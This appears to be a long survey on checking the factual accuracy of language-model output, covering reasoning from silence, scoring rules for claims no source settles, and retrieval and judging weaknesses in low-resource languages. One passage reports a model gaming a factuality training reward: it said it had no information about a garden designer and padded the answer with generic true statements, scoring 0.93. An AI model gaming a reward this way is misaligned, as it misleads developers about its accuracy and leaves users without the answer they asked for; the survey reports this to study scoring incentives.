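People reason from silence in daily life too. Someone who hears a rumour that the president has resigned may reject it because the news would have reported it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analyses this kind of reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011) and in an earlier book, *Relying on Others*. Pedersen and Kallestrup list the five conditions from the book, which together are meant to make such a belief reliable enough for knowledge:

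- There is a source that covers the subject.
- Its coverage is reliable, so it would find out and report the fact.
- Enough time has passed for it to do so.
- It has in fact reported nothing.
- The person would have noticed a report.

A checker breaks the last condition when its search misses a page or its judge misreads one. The third condition is a problem for any recent event.

Pedersen and Kallestrup consider subjects where, for most statements, a person who relies on a source has evidence for the statement if and only if it is true. They conclude that lacking good evidence for one of these statements is good evidence that it is false. They also endorse the philosopher Axel Gelfert's requirement that the information spread beyond whoever first discovered it. For example, a national newspaper may rely on a global news agency, which relies on a reporter in the field. The newspaper's silence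 is informative only if information reliably passes through every step. A county notice about a fine would have to pass through a similar chain to reach a web search.

For Sober, silence is some evidence against a claim whenever *r* is even slightly greater than *f*. Goldberg demands more of a source, since his conditions describe when silence is good enough for knowledge. A checker that reports probabilities can use weak evidence from silence, but one that has to choose between "refuted" and "not enough information" needs a standard closer to Goldberg's. Otherwise it risks premise denial, which means asserting that something doesn't exist without knowing that it doesn't.

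A difficulty for Goldberg's approach is that people can be wrong about what they would have heard. Someone none of whose news sources cover a subject may feel just as sure as someone whose sources cover it well. Kallestrup (2016), in *Knowing from not knowing*, holds that a person can gain knowledge from ignorance if they know independently that they would have known if things had been otherwise. A checker therefore needs evidence about the source's coverage from somewhere other than the failed search, such as the regulator's publication policy.

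*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that some arguments from ignorance are convincing even when a true claim might have stayed unknown. The presumption of innocence is a plausible example. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even though guilty people often leave too little evidence to convict them. The rule determines what the court should do but doesn't establish what happened. Similarly, a newspaper may refuse to print an allegation it can't document, but a fact-checker shouldn't label the allegation false just because it is undocumented.

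### Whether models can tell a complete list from a partial one

A language model that judges claims has to work out from the text whether a source is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CROWN-QA, a test of how well models do this. In every test case, the evidence lacks the item in question. The model must answer "certified negative" if the evidence completely covers what the question asks about, and "unknown" otherwise.

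The main part has 5,000 synthetic examples in 2,500 pairs. The examples in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe the source's coverage. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both examples list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The answer is a certified negative when the list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown when it comes from a "highlights digest".

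A model can make two kinds of error. Over-closure means giving a negative answer when the evidence is incomplete, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete. A model that always answered "no" would have 100% over-closure and no under-closure, and a model that always abstained would have the reverse. The researchers tested three smaller models with seven prompts. The table below covers six of the prompts, and each cell gives the over-closure rate followed by the under-closure rate.

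| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rule | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| Rule stated | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| Rule, with "unknown" when unsure | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |
| Rule, with a second look | 9% / 42% | 17% / 13% | 52% / 2% |
| Describe the coverage before judging | 20% / 14% | 13% / 11% | 56% / 2% |

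Without a rule, all three models gave unjustified negatives more often than unnecessary "unknowns". Those figures may exaggerate the problem because the prompt didn't define the two labels. Stating the rule helped every model overall, and so did adding step-by-step reasoning.

Other changes mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when unsure halved its over-closure but more than doubled its under-closure. Asking it to review its first answer shifted its errors further in the same direction, while the same request increased Gemma's over-closure. Qwen's overall accuracy fell after the review, but a developer who measured only unjustified negatives would think it had greatly improved.

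The models did worst when a list was partial but only the type of source implied it, as with the highlights digest. Across the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" for 0% to 28% of these lists, while they answered correctly for 82% to 100% of the matching complete lists. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they got both members of a pair right in 95% to 100% of cases when the text stated whether the list was complete, but in only 6% to 15% when the type of source implied it.

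Some of these failures are open to dispute. The researchers based the correct labels on how they built the examples, and checked only a sample by hand. The other partial sources were an "activity feed", an "update bulletin" and a "briefing summary", and a reasonable person might wonder whether an activity feed leaves anything out. Even then, "unknown" would be the safer answer, and the models seldom gave it.

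The models did better with sources that were complete but too narrow, such as an index of the conference's main track when the question concerned all tracks. With no rule, Haiku answered "certified negative" to both members of 13% of these pairs, compared with 68% of the pairs with a partial list.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues also made 1,599 examples from real conference proceedings and drug labels. In the proceedings examples, each question covered two collections, and the model was given both complete title indexes, one complete index, or a selection of titles from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly answered "unknown" in 94% to 100% of cases with one complete index. With the selections, Qwen was right in 67% of cases, Haiku in 28% and Gemma in 3%. The same prompt can make one model too cautious and leave another far too confident. With the rule alone, Qwen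 answered "unknown" every time, even when it had both complete indexes, while Gemma answered "certified negative" almost every time.

The drug labels had a partial version that warned that it did not contain all the information needed to use the drug. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got 85% to 100% of these right. This suggests attaching a plain statement of coverage to each document before the judge reads it. The statement has to describe the document the judge actually receives. When the synthetic examples mentioned a complete source without establishing that the displayed list was complete, models given the same prompt got both members of a pair right in only 33% to 76% of cases.

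The results don't cover larger models, which may do better. The task was also easier than ordinary fact-checking in one respect. A checker normally has to establish that the evidence contains no support, but here the researchers had already made sure of that.

### A regulator's register and a web search

The claim that no regulator has fined Ziwa Water differs from the earlier examples because silence counts in its favour. Nobody is likely to publish a page saying that a two-month-old firm has never been fined. A checker that marks a claim "supported" only when a passage states it will never confirm this one, however good its sources are.

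We can apply the formula to the opposite claim, that some regulator has fined the firm. Suppose 4% of comparable firms are fined in their first two months, and keep *f* at 2%. If a web search would find a real fine 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of a fine from 4% to about 3.7%. If a search of a full register would find one 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 0.2%.

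After the web search, the claim that the firm has a clean record is still about 96% likely to be true. Almost all of that confidence comes from the assumption that few new firms receive fines, and the search added very little. If the assistant reported that it had searched the web and found the claim supported, it would be presenting a general expectation about new firms as a finding about this one.

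The register is evidence, but only about the fines it covers. A complete register from the water regulator doesn't record fines from the tax or environmental authorities, so it can't establish that *no* regulator has fined the firm. Using it that way is the same mistake as using a main-track index to answer a question about the whole conference.

The checker also needs to know when the regulator last updated the register and what name it lists the firm under. If the last update was in September, before the firm existed, the lack of an entry is not evidence that the firm wasn't fined. If the firm trades as Ziwa Water but has a different legal name, a search for the trading name may find nothing even though the register lists a fine. If the register is current and a search for the right name finds no fine, the checker can support a narrower claim, such as "The water regulator's register listed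 no fine against Ziwa Water on 1 December 2026."

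## Scoring claims that no source settles

Even a careful checker can't settle some claims. To give a model a single accuracy score, a developer must decide how to count those claims, and that decision can change which of two models scores higher.

### Three scoring rules

Let *S* be the number of claims that the corpus supports, *R* the number it refutes and *U* the number it leaves unsettled. FActScore's fraction treats an unsettled claim exactly like a refuted one:

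supported share = *S* / (*S* + *R* + *U*)

A checker can also leave unsettled claims out of the calculation. Saeed and Razniewski call the result precision:

precision = *S* / (*S* + *R*)

Or it can report three shares separately, dividing *S*, *R* and *U* each by the total number of claims.

Other researchers use "precision" for the supported share. *HalluLens*, a set of tests for invented content in model answers, gives GPT-4o a precision of 71%. That figure counts unsettled claims as failures, so it can't be compared with the 97% precision from Saeed and Razniewski. From here on, "precision" means the version that leaves unsettled claims out.

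Suppose two models each write 100 claims about the same subjects, and one checker judges them all.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supported | 80 | 60 |
| Refuted | 10 | 2 |
| Unsettled | 10 | 38 |
| Supported share | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 89% | 97% |
| Possible true accuracy | 80–90% | 60–98% |

Model A leads 80% to 60% if unsettled claims count as wrong, but model B leads 97% to 89% if they are excluded. The last row gives the range of accuracy that the counts allow. A's accuracy is 80% if all its unsettled claims are false and 90% if they are all true. B's is between 60% and 98%. The ranges overlap, so either model could be more accurate. Both ranges assume that the judge made no mistakes on the claims it settled.

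To see what each rule assumes, let *q* be the share of unsettled claims that are true:

true accuracy = (*S* + *qU*) / (*S* + *R* + *U*)

The supported share counts every unsettled claim as false, so *q*, the share of unsettled claims that are true, is zero. Precision gives the same result as assuming that unsettled claims are true as often as settled ones. For model B, that would make about 37 of its 38 unsettled claims true. If *q* is the same for both models, B is more accurate only when *q* is above 71%. But *q* may well differ, since one model may invent details where the other reports obscure facts.

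Some scoring schemes give partial credit to claims whose sources can't be retrieved. *Nomad* (2026) scores research reports by whether the cited sources support their claims. A claim gets 0.25 if the checker can't retrieve any of the cited content, and nothing if the content is available but doesn't support it. The distinction is fair because a missing page doesn't contradict a claim, but the 0.25 is a convention, not an estimate of how many such claims are true. *Attribute or Abstain* (2026), a study of information about African businesses on the web, instead excludes claims with unreachable sources from its precision score and reports their share separately. This avoids rewarding or punishing a system when websites block automated visitors.

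The rules give odd results when the corpus is very thin. If a checker compares the three claims about Ziwa Water with Wikipedia, all three are unsettled. The supported share is 0%, and precision is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. If the checker uses the open web instead, the firm's own documents support the founding date and the staff number, but the claim about fines remains unsettled. The supported share is now 67% and precision is 100%, although the assistant's text hasn't changed and the firm is the only source.

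### An encyclopedia written from memory

LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that Saeed and Razniewski had models write from memory, shows how much the choice of rule matters at scale. Including the articles by two other models, it reached about 1.3 million articles between January and March 2026. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article. It judged them first against the subject's Wikipedia page, then against at most three pages per subject from the vetted websites, which excluded Wikipedia but included other encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news organisations.

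The GPT-5-mini results come from the random sample of 1,000 subjects mentioned earlier. The figures are averages over articles, so each article has equal weight.

| Subjects and evidence | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 567 with a Wikipedia page, checked against it | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 97.1% |
| 779 with usable pages on the selected sites | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 97.7% |
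| 311 of those 779 that have no Wikipedia page | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 98.3% |

Saeed and Razniewski emphasise that 68.4% is more than 21 points below what models score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. But the same articles score 97.1% on precision, which is above the MMLU result. They acknowledge that unsettled claims cause the gap. A reader who sees only the headline figure could conclude that the model gets nearly a third of its facts wrong, but its true accuracy on these subjects could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

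The figure of 57.6% beyond Wikipedia also depends on leaving out the 122 subjects for which the search found no usable page. If all the claims about those subjects counted as unsettled, the supported share would fall to about 41%.

To test the judge, a person reviewed 99 of its verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind. The reported agreement rates mean the person agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts, 27 of the refuted ones and 31 of the unsettled ones. These rates don't quite match the person's own reported totals of 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 unsettled, since someone who agreed with 27 refuted verdicts must have called at least 27 claims refuted. In a smaller check of 30 verdicts on web evidence, agreement was again lowest for refuted claims, at 70%.

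Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements largely cancel out, because the person's totals are close to 33 of each. That holds for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but in the full results supported claims outnumber refuted ones by more than fifty to one. If 4 in every 33 "supported" verdicts are wrong, about 8% of all claims are wrongly marked as supported. If Wikipedia contradicts one of those four, the refuted share would be about 3% instead of 1.2%. A sample of 33 is too small to correct the refuted share reliably, but it shows that the share is much less certain than it looks.

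### The model's errors or the encyclopedia's gaps

The low refuted share can't show whether the unsettled claims come from Wikipedia's gaps or from the model's errors, but a comparison between models suggests errors. Saeed and Razniewski checked GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on subjects that all three had written about, so Wikipedia's gaps were the same for each. The published averages imply that about 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims were unsettled, compared with about 17% of Llama's, so the difference must come from what the models wrote. Llama probably invented more, since its refuted share was also about three times as high, though it may instead have chosen more true details that Wikipedia omits.

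In one experiment, the model first listed facts about the subject and kept only those in which it had at least 75% confidence. With one of the prompts, this step lowered the unsettled share from 5.8% to 2.9% and the refuted share from 4.5% to 3.4%. The step didn't change what the encyclopedia covered, so some of the unsettled claims were probably guesses. The model may also have kept to better-known facts.

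*HalluLens* avoids claims that no source settles by asking questions whose answers the researchers already have. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages and grouped them by how central each page is in Wikipedia's network of links. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave wrong answers more often on questions from obscure pages, while Llama-3.1-405B's error rate stayed fairly steady. These are older models, but the results show that a model can be less accurate on obscure subjects even when sources refute only a small share of its claims about them.

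Another *HalluLens* test asks models about things that don't exist, such as an animal species with a made-up name. GPT-4o supplied information about invented medicines, animals, plants and bacteria in 66% of cases, and Llama-3.1-405B in 11%. Models that differ this much in how often they invent information probably also differ in the share of their unsettled claims that are true, in which case it would be a mistake to use one value of *q* for every model.

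A more direct approach is to search harder for evidence for claims that a checker has rejected. Min and colleagues did this in 2023 with 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for three elsewhere on the web. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which her Wikipedia page didn't mention but Google Books listed. The other 27 may include true claims that no page records, as well as claims that Wikipedia contradicts. The result therefore doesn't determine *q*, but it suggests that Wikipedia's gaps explained only a small part of ChatGPT's low score.

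Sources are easy to find for biographies of people who have a Wikipedia page, but users ask chatbots about many other subjects. For *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted 7,917 names of people, products, places and other things from real chatbot conversations. Their web search found no Wikipedia page for 52% of the names. They asked 15 models to describe each one and checked the answers against the top ten Google results. All eight models in one comparison, including two that could search the web, did worse on names without a Wikipedia page. The researchers dropped any name for which they could find no usable web page, so the test leaves out the cases where sources are scarcest.

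Zhao and colleagues then reviewed the unsupported claims about 50 of the names by hand. Depending on the model, 19% to 27% of these claims were not mistakes. For GPT-4o, the search had missed the evidence in 11% of cases and the judge had misread it in another 8%. In a separate review of two models with web search, the checker rejected a claim that a camera's touch screen has 4.2 million dots, although the retrieved page gave the number as 4,200,000. A two-label score counts checking errors like these against the model, even though they aren't caused by gaps in the corpus.

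*HalluLens* separates gaps in the source from retrieval misses more clearly. The researchers checked 500 claims from long answers by hand. Annotators judged each claim using only the five Wikipedia passages that the system had selected, then searched the rest of Wikipedia if these didn't settle it. For 15.4% of the claims, Wikipedia contained the evidence but the selected passages did not. Wikipedia could not settle another 5%, so about three-quarters of the apparent gaps were search failures. This proportion wouldn't hold for a thin corpus, because the researchers had written the questions from Wikipedia pages and left out the more obscure half. In 6.8% of cases, such as the claim that human hair consists of keratin, the system reached the right verdict despite the failed search, perhaps because the judge relied on its prior knowledge.

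A claim can also remain unsettled because it is too vague. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster checker in the same family as VeriScore, extracts claims from an answer as written. Human reviewers of its output found that roughly 10% of the claims could not be verified because the answer had left out a name, a date or some other key detail. A search cannot settle "he won the award that year", for example. Opinions cause a similar problem in FActScore, which extracts every statement, verifiable or not. Of the 30 unsupported Perplexity claims that Min and colleagues sorted by cause, five were subjective.

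### Whether unsettled claims should count as errors

Scoring rules create incentives, which is a good reason to count unsettled claims as errors. Suppose a model writes two well-known facts and 98 details that nobody can check. Its precision, which leaves out unsettled claims, is 100%, but its supported share is 2%. If developers choose or train models by precision, they will favour models that make claims the corpus can't settle, whether or not those claims are true.

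Counting unsettled claims as errors also makes sense when the corpus should contain the answer. *HalluLens* does this for its short questions, because each has an answer on a known Wikipedia page. If the judge can't verify an answer against that page, the answer has at best failed to address the question. Counting unsettled claims as errors in long answers, as *HalluLens* also does, is harder to defend. *HalluLens* defines this kind of hallucination as content inconsistent with the model's training data, and it uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data. But models train on far more than Wikipedia, so an unsettled claim may come from a training document outside it.

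The main objection is that the supported share partly measures the corpus. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five methods meant to make its answers more accurate, and scored the results with VeriScore. The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of training method. When they checked the generated biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the supported share fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported.

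Comparing the share of claims that sources support is unfair when subjects have different coverage. A model that writes about village councils will score lower than one that writes about film stars, even if both are equally accurate. Scores based on smaller Wikipedias in other languages have the same problem. If developers use the score as a training reward, the model may also learn to avoid poorly documented subjects.

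Scoring answers by their supported share also leaves an incentive to game the score. Amatya and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the part of the training reward that measures factual support, because nearly everything in it was true. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the supported share by 4 to 15 points for the methods that wrote long answers.

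In one test, VeriScore was less reliable when it rejected claims than when it accepted them. Two researchers from Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the share of claims it marks as supported is probably too low. People who reviewed VeriFastScore found the opposite tendency, as 76% of its verification errors were claims it had wrongly marked as supported. Developers can't assume that different checkers have the same bias.

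The supported share is the better single number for comparing models on the same subjects with the same corpus, because it doesn't reward claims that nobody can check. It is best read as a rough lower bound on accuracy. Precision measures only how often the model is right on claims the corpus can settle. Neither number is enough on its own when the unsettled share is large or differs much between models.

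### What a score report should contain

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the score under another rule and to judge why claims stayed unsettled. A useful report would include:

- **The three counts and the range.** The numbers of supported, refuted and unsettled claims allow a reader to work out the supported share, the precision and the bounds on true accuracy.
- **The corpus and the search.** This covers the date and language of the corpus, the number of passages the judge read, and the share of cited pages that the checker could not open.
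- **The subjects left out.** Saeed and Razniewski publish the number of subjects without usable evidence, which is why it is possible to recalculate their 57.6% as 41%.
- **The number of claims and the share of prompts the model declined.** Min and colleagues recommend reporting both with FActScore. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest supported share but answered only 73% of the prompts. GPT-4o overtook it on the names that all five leading models had described. Some other scores penalise declining directly.
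- **The method of averaging.** If one answer has a single supported claim and another has nine unsupported ones, the supported share is 10% over all claims but 50% as an average over answers. The treatment of answers with no checkable claims matters too. For one method that mostly gave one-word answers, Amatya and colleagues report a supported share of 10% if such answers score zero and 78% if they are excluded.
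- **A human check of each kind of verdict.** The report should weight the error rates by how often each verdict occurs in the full results.
- **A human search for a random sample of the unsettled claims.** The search should go beyond the original corpus and record whether each claim turned out to be true, false, too vague or still unsettled.

The human search narrows the range the most. Suppose a researcher checks half of model B's 38 unsettled claims and finds ten true, three false and six still unsettled. If the other half is similar, B has about 80 true claims, 8 false and 12 unsettled. The range for its accuracy narrows from 60–98% to about 80–92%, though the small sample adds some uncertainty. That range still overlaps model A's 80–90%, so the researcher would have to check more claims from both models before ranking them.

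## Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text, so a checker has few documents to search. The models that retrieve documents and judge claims against them were also trained on little text in that language, which makes them less reliable.

These weaknesses multiply. In an invented example, an English corpus records 90% of the relevant facts, the search finds the right passage 80% of the time, and the judge recognises it 90% of the time. The chance of finding support for a true claim, *r*, is then about 65%. If the figures for another language are 50%, 60% and 70%, *r* is only 21%. With *f* at 2%, as before, a failed search would lower the probability of a claim that started at 50% to about 26% in English, but only to about 45% in the other language. A failed search in the second language is therefore almost no evidence against a claim, even though the search and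 the judge each succeed more than half the time.

### Fewer documents

*FactNet*, by Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), gives a rough idea of how unevenly evidence is spread across languages. A program linked 1.7 billion statements in Wikidata to the sentences, infobox fields and table cells that express them in 316 language editions of Wikipedia. It found about three billion such passages, of which 63.4% were in just five languages and 2.7% were in the 200 languages with the fewest.

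Even when an edition had a page on the right subject, the program found the fact there 79% of the time in high-resource languages and 36% of the time in low-resource ones. Part of this difference arises because the program handles the page templates of small Wikipedias less well. Shen and colleagues estimate that it misses 17% of the evidence in the best-resourced group of languages and 36% in the worst-resourced. A rough correction for those misses would raise the two figures to about 95% and 56%, so the smaller editions probably record fewer of the facts. The count also leaves out facts that nobody has entered in Wikidata, where more than half of the subjects with map coordinates are in Europe and North America.

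Short articles distort factuality scores too. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) rescored 157 people's ChatGPT biographies, which human annotators had already checked for FActScore. They used a machine translation of each person's Wikipedia article from another language edition in place of the English article, and compared the new scores with the human ones. The error was small for French, Spanish and German, and larger for Bengali, Korean, Chinese and Arabic. It shrank steadily as the articles got longer, presumably because a short article leaves more true claims without support.

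Pooling several editions reduced the error to about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the Asian-language articles combined, and to close to zero for all the non-English articles combined. An error of 0.2 is still as large as the gap between models A and B in the earlier scoring example. Not everyone had an article in every edition, so the figures for different languages describe different groups of people. Pooling doesn't help with a local politician who has only one short article, in one language.

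### Weaker retrieval

A test with the same documents in every language can show whether retrieval is weaker in some languages for reasons other than coverage. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 18,000 claims in English and ten African languages, includes such a test on health. Translators put 93 World Health Organization articles and 848 claims about them into all ten African languages.

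The researchers scored each search from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right article was nearer the top of the first ten results. Searching only documents in the claim's own language, a version of the Multilingual E5 model scored 0.63 in English and averaged 0.42 in the African languages. The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain these scores. One large web collection has 239 megabytes of Yoruba and 5 of Wolof, yet the model scored 0.31 in Yoruba and 0.46 in Wolof.

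The researchers then put all eleven languages into one store, so that each claim had eleven correct documents. The African average fell to 0.11 and the English score to 0.23. Azime and colleagues conclude that the models are poor at searching across languages. That is right, but the drop makes mixing the languages look more harmful than it was. A search that ranked the copy in the claim's own language first and found none of the others would score 1 in the first test and about 0.22 in the second. When the researchers counted only copies in the claim's own language, the African average was 0.42 again.

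So this weakness matters mainly when the right document doesn't exist in the user's own language, for example when only an English report can settle a Swahili claim. A model adapted to African languages did about twice as well on the combined store, with an average of 0.22.

Finding the right sentence within a document was also harder. On the health articles, the best score was 0.79 in English, while no model averaged more than 0.41 in the African languages. Replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family raised the average in those languages only from 0.34 to 0.37. On articles originally written in the African languages, simple word matching beat every learned model.

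Retrieval can also favour subjects that are popular worldwide. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) searched a multilingual collection of fact-checks for matches to 1,239 social media posts. A correct match came first for 39% of the posts and was in the top 20 for 88.5%. Covid and vaccines were the subject of 23% of the posts but half of the retrieved fact-checks. A stray piece of JavaScript code also appeared in the top 20 results 159 times.

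The search model may not cause the whole skew, since the collection may contain a lot of fact-checks about Covid. Either way, the search has to find a fact-check on a local matter among many documents on global ones. Using a language model, Qwen3 8B, to judge the relevance of the results raised the share of posts with a correct first match to 63%.

### Weaker judging

Azime and colleagues also tested judging separately from retrieval. They gave models the right document, with the relevant sentences marked, and asked whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. The table shows accuracy on the health claims. Each of the three answers was correct equally often, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33%.

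| Model and prompt | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof | Average of ten African languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, no examples | 83% | 83% | 79% | 74% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-27B, no examples | 84% | 73% | 38% | 48% | 58% |
| AfriqueQwen-14B, no examples | 33% | 35% | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| AfriqueQwen-14B, three examples | 92% | 86% | 79% | 55% | 77% |

GPT-5.2 scored only about five points lower on average in African languages than in English, while Gemma scored 26 points lower. AfriqueQwen, which had extra training on African languages, did no better than chance without worked examples. It did equally badly in English, so the language was not the main problem. Three examples raised its African-language average by 43 points. A low score without examples may therefore mean that a model failed to follow the task, even if it can handle the language. Wolof remained difficult even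 with examples.

Marking the relevant sentences didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 averaged 83% in the African languages without the marks and 79% with them. Azime and colleagues suggest that models often rely on their internal knowledge instead of the evidence. The experiment can't establish this, because the model received the whole document in both conditions. For the health claims, their error analysis suggests instead that marking the evidence made the model more cautious, so it answered "not enough information" more often.

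The other part of AfrIFact uses Wikipedia and news articles originally written in each language, so the claims differ between languages. On these claims, GPT-5.2 scored 98% in English and 71% in Swahili. Swahili has by far the most web text of the ten African languages, and it was the model's best African language on the translated health claims. The Swahili culture and news claims may have been harder, or their labels less reliable, so these scores are a poor way to rank a model's ability in different languages.

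The language of the instructions matters as well. Vykopal and colleagues tested six open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages. The models had to judge whether each fact-check was relevant to the post. With English instructions, the average F1 score was 67 when the post and the fact-check were in the same language and 61 when they were in different languages.

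Translating the instructions into the language of the post made little difference on average, but it sharply lowered scores for Burmese. Qwen3 8B scored about as well on Burmese pairs as on the other languages when the instructions were in English, but its score fell by 23 points when they were in Burmese. Across all models, 9% of the replies to Burmese instructions contained no readable answer. If a checker recorded such replies as "not enough information", a formatting failure would look like a lack of evidence. Developers should try English instructions before concluding that a model can't judge Burmese text.

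Other comparisons find that models do worse in languages with fewer resources. Singhal, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Language Claim Verification*, found this across 15 languages, and *Performance unfairness of large language models in cross-language fact-checking* (2026) found it with 4,500 claims in nine languages. In the nine-language study, restricting the model's role in the prompt reduced the differences between languages, and fine-tuning reduced them more. The study measures inequality with statistics such as the Gini coefficient, which can fall because accuracy dropped in the best-performing languages, so developers also need the accuracy for each language.

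### Judging damaged evidence

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested how two small models cope with incomplete or misleading evidence, which is common in the real world. The test used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checking article from which another model had removed the sentences that revealed the verdict. With the articles otherwise intact, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% in English, 71% in German, 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 58%, 64%, 47% and 34%, respectively.

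Shah then damaged the evidence in four ways. Altering details in the sentences closest to the claim did the most harm, lowering Llama's English score from 80% to 17% at the more severe of two levels. Mixing in random sentences did the least. Shah concludes that the gap between languages widens as the damage gets worse, but Llama's gap between English and Romanian must have narrowed when the evidence was heavily altered. It was 62 points with intact evidence and could be at most 17 points once the English score fell to 17%.

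The scoring also makes these results hard to interpret. Most of the claims were false, none was labelled as supported, and only a verdict of "refuted" counted as correct. When the sentence refuting a claim has been deleted, "not enough evidence" may be the right answer, but it counted as an error. The published percentages appear to be out of all 190 claims. Llama's German score corresponds to 134 claims, although only 109 German claims were labelled as refuted. As Shah acknowledges, the scores largely reflect how often a model answered "refuted".

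### Answers from irrelevant passages

A judge that works in a language it handles poorly may also fail to notice that the search has found nothing useful. Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, tested this with NoMIRACL, a dataset of more than 56,000 questions in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Native speakers wrote the questions and judged whether any of up to ten passages from that language's Wikipedia contained the answer. The models had to say either that an answer was present or that they didn't know. Thakur and colleagues calculated two rates:

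hallucination rate = wrong claims that an answer is present ÷ all questions without an answer in the passages

error rate = wrong replies of "I don't know" ÷ all questions with an answer in the passages

Models such as Llama 2 and Orca 2 had hallucination rates above 88%. Among the best models from each family, all except Mistral often reported an answer that wasn't there, in every language. Mistral and Llama 3 did this less but had error rates of up to 74.9%. GPT-4 had the best balance between the two rates. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but hallucination rate and error rate are still useful measures.

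A model can have a low hallucination rate because it rarely answers. One that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. A separate question is whether it is fair for a model to abstain more often in some languages than in others.

A single accuracy figure would also be misleading. In the full dataset, the passages contain answers to 782 of 4,596 Yoruba questions and 2,072 of 2,295 Finnish questions. A model that always output "I don't know" would be right 83% of the time in Yoruba and 10% of the time in Finnish, without understanding either language.

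Longer answers can also score well for factuality while telling readers less than an English answer would. Shafayat and colleagues found that GPT-4's biographies in Swahili and several European languages had high factuality scores but contained fewer correct facts than its English biographies.

### Searching in English and translating

The main remedy is to translate the query into English, search there, and translate the results back. This costs more than a single search, so *UrduFactCheck*, by Ahmad, Iqbal and colleagues (2025), does it only when Urdu sources seem scarce. The system first searches Google in Urdu. If it gets back fewer than five snippets of text, it also searches in English, translates those results into Urdu, and gives the judge both sets.

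Ahmad and colleagues compared this rule with searching only in Urdu and with always searching in English. The table gives F1 scores for two sets of claims, FacTool-QA (233 claims) and BingCheck (142). Each cell shows the score for true claims, then the score for false ones.

| Search method | GPT-4o, FacTool-QA | GPT-4o, BingCheck | GPT-4o mini, FacTool-QA | GPT-4o mini, BingCheck |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
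| Urdu only | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.48 |
| English added if fewer than five snippets | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.59 |
| Always English | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.60 |

With GPT-4o, the switching rule was no better overall than searching only in Urdu. With GPT-4o mini, it helped on one of the two sets. Always searching in English improved seven of the eight scores. With GPT-4o, always searching in English cost $11.10, compared with $7.64 for the switching rule and $6.48 for searching only in Urdu.

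The rule counts snippets without checking whether they are relevant. A Swahili search for Ziwa Water might return ten pages about lakes, so the system would never switch to English, the language of the firm's press release. It would be better to switch when the judge finds that the first results don't settle the claim, although a weak judge may get that wrong.

The system also has no "not enough information" verdict, so it has to call every claim true or false. On FacTool-QA, when GPT-4o searched only in Urdu, about 65% of the claims it called false were actually true. When it always searched in English, the figure was still 56%. The system probably made some of these errors by treating missing evidence as evidence against the claim.

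Shah's test gives more direct evidence that translation can help a judge, because it compares the same claims before and after translation into English. Llama's score rose from 25% to 64% for Greek and from 18% to 51% for Romanian. Qwen started higher in both languages and gained less, rising from 47% to 51% for Greek and from 34% to 43% for Romanian. The scoring problem still applies, so part of the gain may come from the models answering "refuted" more often.

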